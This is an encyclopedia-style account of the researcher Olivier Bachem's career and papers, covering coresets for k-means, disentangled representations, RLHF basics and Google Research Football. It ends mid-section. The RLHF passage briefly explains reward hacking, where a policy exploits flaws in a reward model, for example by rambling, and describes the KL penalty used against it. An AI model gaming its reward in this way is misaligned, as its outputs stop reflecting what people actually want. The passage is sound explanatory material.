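# Olivier Bachem: research career from ETH Zurich to Google DeepMind

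## Education, posts and present role

Olivier Bachem is a machine-learning researcher at Google DeepMind, Google's artificial-intelligence laboratory. He works on the late stages of training for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Gemini. He began in economics and statistics, then earned a doctorate at ETH Zurich, the Swiss federal technical university, and worked in Zurich at Google Brain, an earlier Google research team. His papers cover shrinking large data sets, finding structure in images, teaching programs to act by trial and error, and fitting language models to human preferences.

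### From economics to machine learning

Bachem earned a bachelor's degree in economics at the University of St. Gallen. According to his Google Research staff profile, *Olivier Bachem*, he then earned two master's degrees, one in quantitative finance from ETH Zurich and the University of Zurich, and one in statistics from ETH, where his thesis won an ETH medal. He went on to a doctorate at ETH in the Learning & Adaptive Systems group, under Andreas Krause. He studied coresets, which are small weighted subsets that can stand in for a whole data set, and other ways of sampling data for large clustering problems.

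In March 2016, before employing him, Google named Bachem one of 39 new doctoral fellows from North America, Europe and the Middle East. Google Research's *Announcing the 2016 Google PhD Fellows* lists him under machine learning. He was also an associated fellow of the Max Planck ETH Center for Learning Systems, which ETH runs with Germany's Max Planck Society.

ETH Zurich published Bachem's 176-page thesis, *Sampling for Large-Scale Clustering*, in June 2018 as dissertation number 25019. An older catalogue entry lists Krause, Thomas Hofmann and Shai Ben-David as supervisors, while a newer one lists them as examiners. The newer label fits better, since the Google profile names only Krause as supervisor.

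### Google Brain and the merger of 2023

Bachem was a research scientist at Google Brain. His Google profile and *Olivier Bachem*, his guest page at the machine-learning podcast TWIML, both list the post without a starting date. On the podcast, he discussed two projects from those years. One, on disentangled representations, won a best paper award in 2019 at ICML, one of the field's main conferences.

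On 20 April 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind, the AI company that Demis Hassabis co-founded in 2010. Hassabis took charge of the new unit and described the merger to staff in a memo that Google DeepMind (2023) published the same day. Alba and Love (2023), reporting for Bloomberg, described it as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind in the AI race.

Bachem probably joined Google DeepMind through the merger rather than by changing jobs, since the merger took in the whole Brain team and he was on it. His colleagues also stayed much the same. Johan Ferret, Sertan Girgin, Léonard Hussenot, Nikola Momchev, Piotr Stanczyk and Nino Vieillard co-wrote a 2023 paper with him that is listed on the Google profile, and all six were core contributors with him to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). Nothing about his career requires a separate move to explain it, but this remains an inference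 because neither the memo nor the news report mentions him.

### His present title

The Google profile is out of date. It still places him at Brain, but its publication list includes a paper from the July 2023 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, three months after the merger. The *Olivier Bachem* page on dblp, a computer-science bibliography, is also out of date and still lists him at ETH.

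A better guide is *Olivier Bachem*, an entry in LLMpeople, a public directory of AI researchers, whose editors last reviewed the entry on 2 April 2026. It lists him as a director and research scientist at Google DeepMind who works on learning from human feedback, post-training and machine learning at scale, and it cites his homepage as its official source. *Olivier Bachem* in The Org, a business directory, gives the same title, but this adds little if both directories drew on what he has written about himself. "Director and research scientist, as of April 2026" is therefore a reasonable description, though it doesn't rest on a statement by Google.

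Google's own Gemma 4 report, from July 2026, is newer. It shows that he was still working on the company's open language models, but its contributor lists don't include job titles.

None of this establishes that Bachem heads the Gemma work. His regular co-author Dadashi writes in *Robert Dadashi's Homepage* that he has led the post-training of Gemma models since late 2023, and Hussenot, another regular co-author, writes in *Léonard Hussenot* that he leads the Gemma post-training team. A director could well oversee such a team, but neither man describes the reporting lines.

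### Training, rewards and human preferences

A language model is a neural network, a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, a computer feeds it an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The computer repeats this an enormous number of times. In the first and longest phase, called pretraining, the examples are ordinary text and the task is to predict the next word or piece of a word.

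A pretrained model can continue text well but is not yet good at answering people. It may respond to a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training is all the work that turns such a model into a usable assistant. It normally begins with fine-tuning, which is more training of the same kind on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. The choice of examples matters a great deal. For Gemma 4, the team removed examples with unsafe answers and examples in which a model misstated its own identity. It also added examples that encourage hedging and refusal, to make the model invent fewer facts.

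Unlike fine-tuning, reinforcement learning does not need a good answer to copy. The system being trained, called the policy, tries something, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a high reward. The policy can be a program that chooses moves in a video game or a language model that writes a chatbot's answers. Suppose a language model writes four answers to the same question and they earn rewards of 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, for an average of 0.5. A simple method of reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters to make the second answer more probable and the first and last less probable. It does not push the third answer's probability up or down, because that answer's reward equals the average.

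The difficulty is getting the numbers. A game has a score and a program can check a sum, but nobody has a formula for scoring how helpful an explanation is or how tactful a letter is. People can judge these, but they are slow, and inconsistent when asked for marks out of ten. They do better at saying which of two answers they prefer.

Take the question of how long to boil an egg. Answer A gives seven minutes for a soft yolk and ten for a hard one. Answer B is a paragraph about the history of breakfast. A person picks A. To turn that choice into a score, researchers train a second network, the reward model, which reads a question with an answer and puts out a single number. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, links the scores to the choice:

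probability that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the untrained reward model gives A 0.2 and B 0.5, the formula puts the chance of preferring A at about 43%, which is a poor prediction of what the person did. Training adjusts the parameters to raise that probability. If the scores end up at 1.1 for A and −0.4 for B, the chance is about 82%. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. The size of the gap reflects how much people agree. If only six people in ten prefer A, the best-fitting gap is about 0.4.

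After many thousands of such comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no human has read. This makes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) possible. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards the kinds of answer that score well. The abstract of *Asynchronous RLHF*, a paper listed on the researcher Rishabh Agarwal's page at Mila, the Quebec AI institute, describes the dominant form of RLHF as "online and on-policy", meaning that the answers come from the current policy rather than from a stock of old ones.

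The weak point is that the reward model is only an imitation of human judgement. If it has picked up a liking for long answers, the policy will learn to ramble. Gaining a high score through such a flaw is reward hacking. A common defence is to charge the policy for drifting away from the model it started as:

net reward = score − β × ln(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

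The number β controls how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the starting model. Suppose an odd answer scores 2.0, and its probability has risen from one in a million under the starting model to one in ten under the policy. With β at 0.1, the penalty is about 1.15, which leaves a net reward of 0.85. A plain answer that scores 1.1, and whose probability has not changed, is now worth more. The penalty restrains the policy but doesn't fix the reward model, so the odd answer would still come out ahead if its score were high enough.

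### What an author list can show

Bachem published nearly all of his work with co-authors, often many of them, and the order of names is only a rough guide to his part in each paper. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the hands-on work and the last has often supervised it, but this is a custom, not a rule. Footnotes sometimes mark equal contributions. The order gives hardly any indication of what authors in the middle of the list did.

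Author order is only a partial guide to Bachem's role on a paper. The *Bachem, Olivier* page of ML Anthology, a catalogue of conference and journal papers, lists him last on several 2020 papers about disentangled representations, with Francesco Locatello first. This suggests a guiding role, but the order cannot simply reflect seniority, because Bernhard Schölkopf, a Max Planck director and by far the more established scientist, is listed just before him. On another 2020 paper, about removing shortcuts in self-supervised learning, Bachem is second of four, which suggests very little about his role.

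In more recent work, Bachem is last of twenty authors on BOND, a method for training language models that dblp lists under 2025, and sixth of eight on another paper from the same year. Being listed last is compatible with supervising the work, but several of the twenty may have shared that task. Unless a paper states who did what, his individual contribution to it is unknown.

Large company reports order names differently. Gemma 4's core contributors are listed alphabetically, which puts Bachem fifth. The grouping is more informative than the order. Hassabis, who runs the laboratory, appears only in the longer list of ordinary contributors, so "core" seems to reflect closeness to the project rather than rank. It does not show which part of the model Bachem worked on.

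## Doctoral research on summarizing large data sets for clustering

Bachem's doctoral papers address how to sort data into groups when the data set is too large to read many times. His regular co-authors were Andreas Krause, his supervisor, and Mario Lucic, also in ETH's computer science department. Hamed Hassani, from the same department, joined them for the work on choosing starting points.

### k-means and the coreset guarantee

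k-means clustering looks for k centres that lie close to the data. For a set of centres Q, the cost is

cost(Q) = sum over all points x of (distance from x to the nearest centre in Q)²

If four points lie on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 9, and the centres are at 1 and 9, the squared distances from the points to their nearest centres add up to 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2. The best single centre is the mean, 3, which gives a total of 9 + 4 + 1 + 36 = 50.

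The usual method, Lloyd's algorithm, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats. Each round computes the distance from every point to every centre, which is about 14.6 million distances for 145,751 points and 100 centres.

The weights in a coreset let each of its few points stand for many others. The coreset must satisfy the following condition for every possible set of k centres:

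(1 − ε) × cost on the full data ≤ weighted cost on the coreset ≤ (1 + ε) × cost on the full data

The condition holds for every set of centres, good or bad, so any clustering program that accepts weights can work on the coreset alone. If ε is below 1/3, the best centres for the coreset have a clustering error on the full data of at most 1 + 3ε times the minimum. With an ε of 0.1, the error is at most 30% above the minimum.

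Coresets were already an established tool in computational geometry. Bachem, Lucic and Krause (2015), in *Coresets for Nonparametric Estimation*, extended them to DP-means, a variant of k-means that adds a fixed penalty for each extra cluster instead of fixing the number of clusters in advance. In one test, DP-means ran 45 times faster on a coreset than on the full data, with an error of 2.4%, compared with 22.5% for a uniform random sample of the same size.

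### Why a random sample is not enough

*Practical Coreset Constructions for Machine Learning* (Bachem, Lucic and Krause, 2017), a survey that lists Bachem and Lucic as equal contributors, gives a simple case in which uniform sampling fails. In a data set with n − 1 points at 0 and one point at 1, the lone point accounts for the entire cost of a single centre at 0. A sample that misses it gives an estimated cost of zero, and a sample of 1,000 points from a million will miss it about 999 times in 1,000. To include it reliably, the sample must be about as large as the data set.

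The remedy is importance sampling, which draws influential points more often and gives them smaller weights to compensate. A point's influence is its sensitivity, the largest share of the total cost it could account for under any set of centres. Nobody can compute this directly for every point, so the older construction, published by Lucic, Bachem and Krause in 2016, estimates it from a rough clustering.

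The rough clustering comes from the first stage of k-means++, a popular algorithm from 2007. It picks one data point at random as a centre, then picks each further centre from the data with probability proportional to a point's squared distance from the nearest centre already chosen. Points that are far from their rough centre or in small clusters get high sensitivity scores and are more likely to enter the coreset.

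Each new centre changes the distances, so the program has to go through the data again before it can choose the next one. With k = 500, it has to make 500 passes one after another, which is very slow when the data are stored on many machines.

### Lightweight coresets

Bachem, Lucic and Krause (2018), in *Scalable k-Means Clustering via Lightweight Coresets*, replaced the rough clustering with a single point, the mean of the data. The price is a weaker guarantee. For every set of k centres, the gap between the cost on the full data and the cost on the coreset is at most

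(ε/2) × cost on the full data + (ε/2) × cost of one centre at the mean

The second term is an additive error that depends on how spread out the data are and does not shrink when the centres fit well. In the four-point example with centres at 1 and 9, an ε of 0.1 allows an ordinary coreset to be wrong by 0.2. A lightweight coreset may be wrong by 0.1 + 2.5 = 2.6, which is more than the true cost of 2. The lightweight guarantee is therefore of little use for tight clusters that lie far apart. It is much more useful when even good centres leave a fair share of the spread unexplained.

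The authors argue that a further additive error does little harm because data are usually a sample from a larger population, and the known bounds on sampling error are already additive. They could not drop the first term, because moving the centres far enough from the data would make the gap grow without limit while the spread stayed fixed.

The sampling rule gives each point x the probability

q(x) = 1/(2n) + d(x,μ)² / (2 Σ d(x′,μ)²)

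where n is the number of points, μ is their mean, d is distance, and the sum runs over all points x′. Half of the probability is the same for every point. The other half goes to points in proportion to their squared distance from the mean. Each of the m sampled points then gets the weight 1/(m·q(x)).

| Point | Squared distance from the mean | Probability q | Weight if m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0.215 | 2.33 |
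| 1 | 4 | 0.165 | 3.03 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.135 | 3.70 |
| 9 | 36 | 0.485 | 1.03 |

Two uniform draws miss the point at 9 about 56% of the time, but two draws under this rule miss it only 27% of the time. The weights make the estimated cost correct on average for any set of centres, as they would under any rule that gives every point some chance of being drawn. The choice of rule determines how far the estimate from a single sample is likely to be from the true cost. In the survey's example of a lone point among n, the lightweight rule gives that point a probability of exactly one half, however large n is.

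The program needs one pass over the data to find the mean and another to compute the probabilities and draw the points, whatever the value of k. Both passes can run on many machines at once. Each machine sends the count, sum and sum of squares of its points to a central machine, which uses them to set how many points each machine draws. The result is as accurate as it would be on a single computer.

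How many points are enough? Bachem and his co-authors proved that a sample of order

(dk log k + log(1/δ)) / ε²

is a lightweight coreset with probability at least 1 − δ, where d is the number of measurements per data point. The size of the full data set does not appear. The best bound they knew for the older construction was larger by a factor of about k log k. The saving comes from the weaker guarantee: the total sensitivity, averaged over the points, is bounded by 32 for every data set, whereas for ordinary coresets it can grow with k.

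### What the experiments found

The team tested the method on four data sets. They drew a sample, clustered it with k-means++, and summed the squared distances from each point in the full data to its nearest centre. The error is how much larger this sum is than when k-means++ runs on the full data, averaged over 50 runs. The table gives results for two of the data sets, 145,751 protein records and 488,565 pairs of RNA sequences, with k = 100 clusters and a sample size of m = 1,000.

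| | Uniform sample | Lightweight coreset | Older coreset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein records, error | 195.1% | 18.5% | 16.0% |
| Protein records, speedup | 2,244-fold | 828-fold | 125-fold |
| RNA pairs, error | 98.5% | 29.5% | 20.7% |
| RNA pairs, speedup | 774-fold | 115-fold | 11-fold |

On the protein records, the lightweight method took 0.42 seconds, compared with 345 seconds for the full data, and was only a little less accurate than the older coreset. The accuracy gap was larger on the RNA data and widened as the number of clusters (k) increased. At k = 500, the lightweight method had an error of 189.2%, compared with 68.8% for the older coreset. On a set of 515,345 songs, however, the lightweight method was slightly more accurate than the older coreset at k = 500.

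With a larger sample of 5,000 protein records, the lightweight coreset's error fell to 6.8%, with a 190-fold speedup. Uniform sampling was no faster at that size and still had an error of 33.8%.

The method worked with much smaller samples than the theory could justify, so these results do not test the size formula. Each protein record has 74 measurements, so with ε at 0.1 and the formula's unknown constant set to 1, the required sample would be more than three million points, far more than the data set contains.

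### A correction to earlier proofs

The 2018 paper also corrected a mistake in earlier coreset proofs, including one by the same three authors. The proofs must hold for infinitely many sets of centres at once, which requires a number that measures how varied the possible cost functions are.

One such number is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of points that a family of shapes can split in every possible way. For example, to split three points in every way, the family must pick out each of their eight subsets. The pseudo-dimension extends this idea from yes-or-no splits to numerical values. A sampling theorem that Li, Long and Srinivasan published in 2001 relies on it.

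Feldman and Langberg (2011), Balcan, Ehrlich and Liang (2013), and Lucic, Bachem and Krause (2016) all used that theorem with the primal shattering dimension instead. This is roughly the smallest D for which the family splits any m points in at most m^D ways. For k-means it is at most of order dk.

The primal shattering dimension and the VC dimension are related but can differ. If a family has primal shattering dimension D and splits m points in every way, it produces 2^m splits, so 2^m can be no larger than m^D. With D = 100, this still allows an m of nearly 1,000. In general, a primal shattering dimension of D limits the VC dimension only to order D log D, which for k-means is order dk log(dk).

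Bachem, Lucic, Hassani and Krause had proved a sharper bound of order dk log k in *Uniform Deviation Bounds for Unbounded Loss Functions like k-Means* (2017). With this bound, the sample sizes proved sufficient in the three earlier papers grow by a factor of log k, or about 4.6 for k = 100, but the algorithms stay the same.

In early 2018 it was still an open question whether the extra factor was real or just a weakness of the proof. Csikós, Kupavskii and Mustafa (2018) settled the underlying geometric question in *Optimal Bounds on the VC-dimension*, showing that when the dimension d is at least four, combinations of k half-spaces (each everything on one side of a flat boundary) can have a VC dimension of order dk log k. They cite Bachem's thesis and credit him with pointing out that several learning theory papers had falsely assumed the smaller value, a rare individual acknowledgment from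 outside researchers.

*VC-Dimension and Generalization in Geometric Machine Learning with Applications to Active Learning* (2026) extends the lower bound to unions of k balls of equal radius. These unions are closer to k-means, because the points within a given distance of their nearest centre form such a union.

### Faster starting points

Two papers from 2016 take a different approach to the same bottleneck. Lloyd's algorithm can produce a poor clustering if it starts from poor centres. k-means++ chooses good starting centres but needs k passes over the data. *Approximate K-Means++ in Sublinear Time* (Bachem, Lucic and colleagues, 2016) replaced those passes with a Markov chain, a random walk in which each step depends only on the current position.

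To choose the next centre, the program starts at a random data point and proposes another. If the proposed point is farther from the existing centres, the program moves there. If it is closer, the program moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the squared distances. For example, from a point with squared distance 4, it would accept a point with squared distance 1 a quarter of the time. After m steps, the current point becomes the new centre. Because the program uses only ratios, it never needs the sum over the whole data set that made the full passes necessary. As the number of steps grows, its choices approach those of k-means++.

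On a data set of 11.6 million points, a 20-step walk gave a clustering error within 0.05% of that of k-means++ and computed about 570 times fewer distances. On cellphone accelerometer readings, a walk of the same length left a gap of 63.58%. The proof assumes that extreme points are rare and that the data are not concentrated in a few spots. If all the points but one are close together, the walk needs about as many steps as there are points to find the distant one.

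*Fast and Provably Good Seedings for k-Means*, which the same four authors gave as an oral presentation at the NIPS conference in 2016, removes these assumptions. Bachem and colleagues make a single pass over the data after choosing the first centre. From then on, half of the proposals are uniform and half favour points far from that centre, much like the later lightweight rule. For any data set, the expected cost is then at most

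8(log₂ k + 2) × the optimal cost + ε × the cost of one centre at the mean

The first term is the guarantee of k-means++ itself, and the second shrinks as the walk gets longer. For k = 200 and ε = 0.1, about 720 steps are enough, however many points there are. On the accelerometer data, 20 steps now gave an error of 1.45% and reduced distance computations 33-fold instead of 40-fold.

The algorithm, AFK-MC², is still a benchmark ten years later. In one test in *Fast k-means Seeding Under The Manifold Hypothesis* (2026), AFK-MC² took 24.4 seconds to choose 1,000 centres. The paper's new method took 4.3 seconds, with almost the same clustering error.

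### Later assessments and newer coresets

Draganov, Saulpic and Schwiegelshohn (2024) report the most thorough outside test of lightweight coresets in *Settling Time vs. Accuracy Tradeoffs for Clustering Big Data*. They note the weaker guarantee and show how it can matter. A method that favours points far from the mean is likely to miss a small cluster close to it. In their illustration, such a cluster holds about 400 of 100,000 points, and the coreset contains 200 points. If the cluster sat right at the mean, lightweight sampling would draw 0.4 points from it on average, half as many as uniform sampling.

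They measured distortion, the ratio between the cost of a clustering on the summary and on the full data, where 1 is perfect. On artificial data with very unequal clusters, lightweight coresets averaged 2.17 and their own method 1.12, but on most of the seven real data sets the two methods performed about equally well. On the starting points of taxi rides in Porto, lightweight coresets did better, with 2.4 against 4.64, while uniform sampling failed completely.

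Their method, Fast-Coreset, gives the full guarantee in close to the time it takes to read the data, which removes much of the theoretical case for accepting an additive error. It first reduces the number of dimensions, then finds a rough clustering with a tree of nested boxes, which avoids comparing every point with every centre. In practice lightweight coresets were still faster, and the researchers did not declare any method the best. They also tried "welterweight" coresets, which extend the lightweight idea by using a few rough centres instead of one.

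Later theory has also improved on the 2018 size bound. According to *Sensitivity Sampling for k-Means* (2024), sampling by sensitivity gives ordinary coresets whose size does not depend on the number of dimensions. *When is Uniform Sampling Optimal?* (2026) puts the best possible worst-case size, up to logarithmic factors, at the smaller of k^1.5/ε² and k/ε⁴. For k = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is about 100,000 points, compared with more than three million from the lightweight formula for the protein records. The comparison is rough because both figures leave out constants, and lightweight coresets may need fewer points than their 2018 proof requires.

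The older bound depends on the dimension d because of how it was proved. Cohen-Addad, Draganov and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of argument, with the extra log k, in *A Tight VC-Dimension Analysis of Clustering Coresets with Applications*. They point out that for ordinary Euclidean distance this argument gives a bound that grows with d, although other proofs avoid that growth.

Other recent work re-examines when a plain random sample is good enough. Bachem and his co-authors gave one answer in 2017, showing that the sample has to be larger when the data has higher kurtosis, a measure of how far the most extreme points stick out. For the lone point among n, the kurtosis is about n, which is consistent with the failure of random sampling in that example. *Coresets for k-Means* (2026) applies a similar condition within each cluster instead of to the data as a whole, and proves a guarantee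 for uniform samples over a restricted family of solutions.

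## Large-scale experiments at Google Brain in Zurich

At Google Brain, Bachem turned from proofs about clustering to experiments in which a team trained thousands of models under identical conditions. The best known is the study of disentangled representations that won the ICML award in 2019. Its first author, Francesco Locatello, was then a doctoral student at ETH Zurich and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. According to the institute's press release, *MPI for Intelligent Systems Scientists among the winning team* (2019), Locatello visited Google's Zurich office and worked closely with Bachem to run the experiments on Google's computers. Bachem is the paper's last author, and he and Locatello are its corresponding authors. The other authors are Stefan Bauer, Mario Lucic, Gunnar Rätsch, Sylvain Gelly and Bernhard Schölkopf.

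### Separating the factors behind an image

A picture of a simple scene has thousands of pixel values but may depend on only a few factors. Pictures in Shapes3D, one of the study's data sets, depend on six: the object's shape, size and colour, the colours of the floor and wall, and the camera angle. A representation is a short list of numbers that a network computes from the picture. In a disentangled representation, each factor affects only its own part of the list, so changing the wall colour changes only one number.

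Bauer explained the appeal with the example of a robot arm that has learned to pick up red squares but fails when faced with a yellow triangle. If the robot's encoding represented colour and shape separately, the robot might not need new training for every combination. Researchers hoped to learn such encodings unsupervised, from pictures without colour or shape labels.

All six methods in the study extend the variational autoencoder, a pair of networks. The encoder turns a picture into ten numbers, each with a margin of uncertainty. The decoder tries to redraw the picture from values drawn at random within those margins. The β-VAE, the simplest of the six, maximizes

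quality of the redrawn picture − β × distance of the code from independent Gaussians

where a Gaussian is the bell-shaped normal distribution. Setting β above 1 leaves less room for information in the code, in the hope that the network will find it most efficient to store each factor separately. AnnealedVAE starts with very little room and gradually adds more, so that the network can learn one factor at a time. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalize statistical dependence between the ten numbers, and the two versions of DIP-VAE push the correlations between them towards zero.

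### The impossibility theorem

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved that no unsupervised method can find the true factors in every data set.

Suppose each picture depends on an object's position, z₁, and its brightness, z₂. The two are independent, and each follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Plotted with z₁ across and z₂ up, the pictures form a round cloud of points. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives new coordinates:

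u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2
u₂ = (z₂ − z₁) / √2

A round cloud looks the same from every angle, so u₁ and u₂ are also independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. But each mixes position and brightness. An object with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 1 has u₁ = 1.41 and u₂ = 0. If only its brightness changes, from 1 to 2, both numbers change, u₁ to 2.12 and u₂ to 0.71.

One decoder could draw pictures from z₁ and z₂, while another receives u₁ and u₂, rotates them back by 45 degrees, and then draws in the same way. Both would produce exactly the same pictures with the same frequencies, so a method given only pictures cannot determine which pair of coordinates is the real one, however many pictures it has.

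The proof extends this to any independent factors with continuous distributions. It converts each factor to its percentile, and each percentile to the matching value of a Gaussian. It then applies any of the infinitely many rotations that mix all the old coordinates into every new one, and reverses the two conversions. The new coordinates have the same distribution as the original factors, but a change in any one factor changes all the new coordinates.

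Locatello and his co-authors described the result as "perhaps unsurprisingly" true. Hyvärinen and Pajunen had published a similar result in 1999 for nonlinear independent component analysis, the problem of recovering independent signals from a complicated mixture. The main new contribution in 2019 was an explicit method for constructing the completely entangled alternative.

Under the theorem, a method can still succeed on data with a particular structure if it has a suitable inductive bias. The bias must select one of the many solutions that fit equally well, and that solution must be the true one for the data. In the example, a bias toward decoders without the extra rotation would lead the method to recover position and brightness, but it would give the wrong factors on data whose real factors were u₁ and u₂.

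Experiments were needed to determine whether the existing methods already had suitable biases. The theorem could not settle this, partly because its proof assumes continuous factors, while the factors in the usual test images take a limited set of values.

### More than 12,000 models

The team trained each of the six methods at six regularization strengths, which set the weight of the extra penalty. They repeated every combination with 50 random seeds, the numbers that fix chance elements of training such as a network's initial parameters. With seven data sets, this makes 6 × 6 × 50 × 7 = 12,600 models, although Bachem (2019) gives 12,800 in his Google blog post on the study, *Evaluating the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Every method used the same network architecture and training settings, and the team fixed the regularization strengths in advance.

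Four of the data sets were standard collections of simple images: flat shapes, cars, toys and the Shapes3D scenes. The team made the other three by adding random colours, noise or patches of Edvard Munch's *The Scream* to the flat shapes. The true factors are known in all seven, so the researchers could score every model, even though they trained the models without them.

They used six metrics, because the field had no agreed definition of disentanglement. The mutual information gap, for example, measures how much more information about a factor is contained in the most informative number in the code than in the second most informative. In the rotated example the gap is zero, since u₁ and u₂ are equally informative about position. The FactorVAE score uses batches of pictures that share one factor, such as wall colour, and tests whether that factor can be identified from which number varies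 least. Five of the six metrics broadly agreed, strongly on some data sets and mildly on others. The exception was Modularity, which measures whether each number depends on at most one factor.

The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in scores, averaged over the data sets and metrics. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% was due to the random seed. In Bachem's summary, seeds and settings "seem to matter more than the model choice". A lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good setting. These percentages depend on the range of regularization strengths the team chose, and the authors acknowledge that some methods might have done better with other strengths.

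Stronger regularization generally made the randomly drawn codes less correlated, as intended. But researchers normally use the mean of each number as the representation, not a random draw, and the means generally became more correlated. Only DIP-VAE-I, which penalizes correlations between the means directly, avoided this.

Such variation would matter less if researchers could recognize the good runs, but quantities that need no labels, such as the error in the redrawn pictures, showed no consistent relation to disentanglement. The team also used labels to choose the best setting on one data set, then reused that setting elsewhere. They compared the resulting model with a randomly chosen one 10,000 times, always with a new seed. The table shows how often the reused setting matched or beat the random choice.

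| | Same data set | Random data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same metric | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Random metric | 62.6% | 54.9% |

A rule no better than chance would score about 50%. Reusing a setting works well on the data set that already has labels, where it is least needed, but it is barely better than chance when both the data set and the metric change.

The last experiment tested whether disentanglement makes later learning easier. The team trained simple classifiers to predict the true factors from each representation, and divided their accuracy after 100 examples by their accuracy after 10,000. Representations with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios.

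The researchers warned against drawing broad conclusions from this result. Their models were not reliably disentangled, so models trained with some labels might produce different results. They had tested only one kind of task and had not studied interpretability or fairness. Even the positive results were ambiguous. On some data sets, representations with higher scores led to more accurate classifiers, but perhaps only because the scores partly reflect how much information a representation contains.

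Evidence of practical benefits came soon afterwards. Van Steenkiste, Locatello and colleagues (2019), with Bachem as last author, tested 360 models on pattern-completion puzzles like those in a Raven's matrices intelligence test. Disentangled representations helped when there were few training examples. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, also list uses in fair classification and on real robot data.

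### The award and the follow-up studies

ICML's website confirms the award, listing two winners for 2019 under the label "Outstanding Paper". The other winning paper, by David Burt, Carl Rasmussen and Mark van der Wilk, is on a faster approximation for Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves. Both the Max Planck press release and Cambridge MLG's *12 papers with MLG authors appeared at ICML 2019* (2019) call the prize the Best Paper Award, so the two names refer to the same thing. ICML accepted 774 of 3,424 submissions that year, according to the Oxford research group OxCSML (2019).

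Bachem and his colleagues then studied how little supervision would make disentanglement reliable. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained over 52,000 models and found that 100 labelled pictures, or 0.01% of the largest data set, were enough to identify good models. The impossibility theorem no longer applies, because the labels reveal some true values of the factors. In the two-factor example, a few pictures with known positions would show that z₁ follows position exactly and u₁ does not.

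Model selection still worked with imprecise labels, whether the team sorted each factor into at most five coarse values or gave each label a 10% chance of being random. Labelling only two of the factors worsened selection more, so the team recommended labelling many factors roughly instead of a few precisely. Using the 100 labels in training gave better results than using them only to choose among trained models.

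In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020), Locatello, Poole and colleagues used no labels, only pairs of pictures in which some factors had changed and others had not, as in two nearby frames of a video. They proved that knowing how many factors changed is enough to separate them, even without knowing which ones changed. In the rotated example, if only brightness differs between two pictures, z₂ changes and z₁ does not, whereas u₁ and u₂ both change. An encoding in which only one number changes therefore cannot be the rotated one. The proof assumes unlimited data, a fixed number of changes and enough variety in which factors the pairs share.

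Their program also estimates the number of changes from the pictures. It encodes each picture as a list of numbers, measures how much each number differs between the two lists, and sets a threshold halfway between the smallest and largest difference. If the differences are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 3.9, the threshold is 2.0, and the program treats the first three numbers as shared. It replaces each shared number with an average of the two versions and has to redraw both pictures from the result. This forces it to put whatever changed into the fourth number.

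The team compared 6,000 models trained on pairs of images with 9,000 unsupervised models, on five data sets that included photographs of a real robot arm. The models trained on pairs clearly outperformed the unsupervised ones, and did best when few factors changed between the two images. Reconstruction error now helped identify the good models, so the team could also select models without labels.

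The representations also helped classifiers handle unfamiliar combinations, for instance when every training picture showed a red object and no test picture did. Accuracy still tended to be lower than on ordinary test pictures. The main reservation is that the researchers built the pairs themselves from data sets with known factors, and left the harder test on real data with unrecorded factors to future work.

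Researchers now study the wider problem, called identifiability, by asking which assumptions let them determine the hidden factors from the data, apart from harmless differences such as the factors' order. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) gives conditions under which pictures alone are enough to determine the factors. The central assumption is that different factors change the picture in perpendicular directions when each pixel is treated as a dimension.

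Suppose that in a two-pixel picture, raising z₁ changes the pixels by (3, 0) and raising z₂ changes them by (0, 1), which are perpendicular directions. Raising u₁ changes the pixels in the direction (3, 1) and raising u₂ in the direction (−3, 1). These are not perpendicular, so the assumption excludes the rotated version. If the two factors were equally strong, the rotated directions would also be perpendicular, and the assumption alone would not exclude them. Such results are compatible with the 2019 theorem because they state the kind of inductive bias it requires.

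Other work drops the requirement that the factors be independent. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) covers hidden features that influence one another and proves that data from enough different environments determine both the features and the pattern of influence between them, up to a limited ambiguity. The proof assumes infinite data, so it does not show how much data a practical method would need.

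Measuring disentanglement is a separate difficulty. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues extended the original study to more than 14,000 models and found systematic differences between the metrics. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) examines the challenges of evaluating whether learned representations are identifiable.

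### Reinforcement learning, from football to simulated robots

During the disentanglement work, Bachem also helped build a video game for reinforcement learning. Kurach and Bachem (2019) announced it in *Introducing Google Research Football*, four days before the ICML award. The game simulates full football matches, with fouls, corners and offsides, and builds on an existing open-source game by Bastiaan Schuiling. Football is a demanding test because a program has to combine close ball control with passing and longer-term strategy.

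The simulator runs about 25 million steps a day on one six-core computer. A program can receive either the players' positions or the raw pixels, and researchers can switch off the game's randomness to repeat an experiment exactly. They can reward goals alone or add a reward for moving the ball towards the opponent's goal. The Football Academy is a set of short beginner exercises, such as scoring into an empty goal or finishing a counter-attack.

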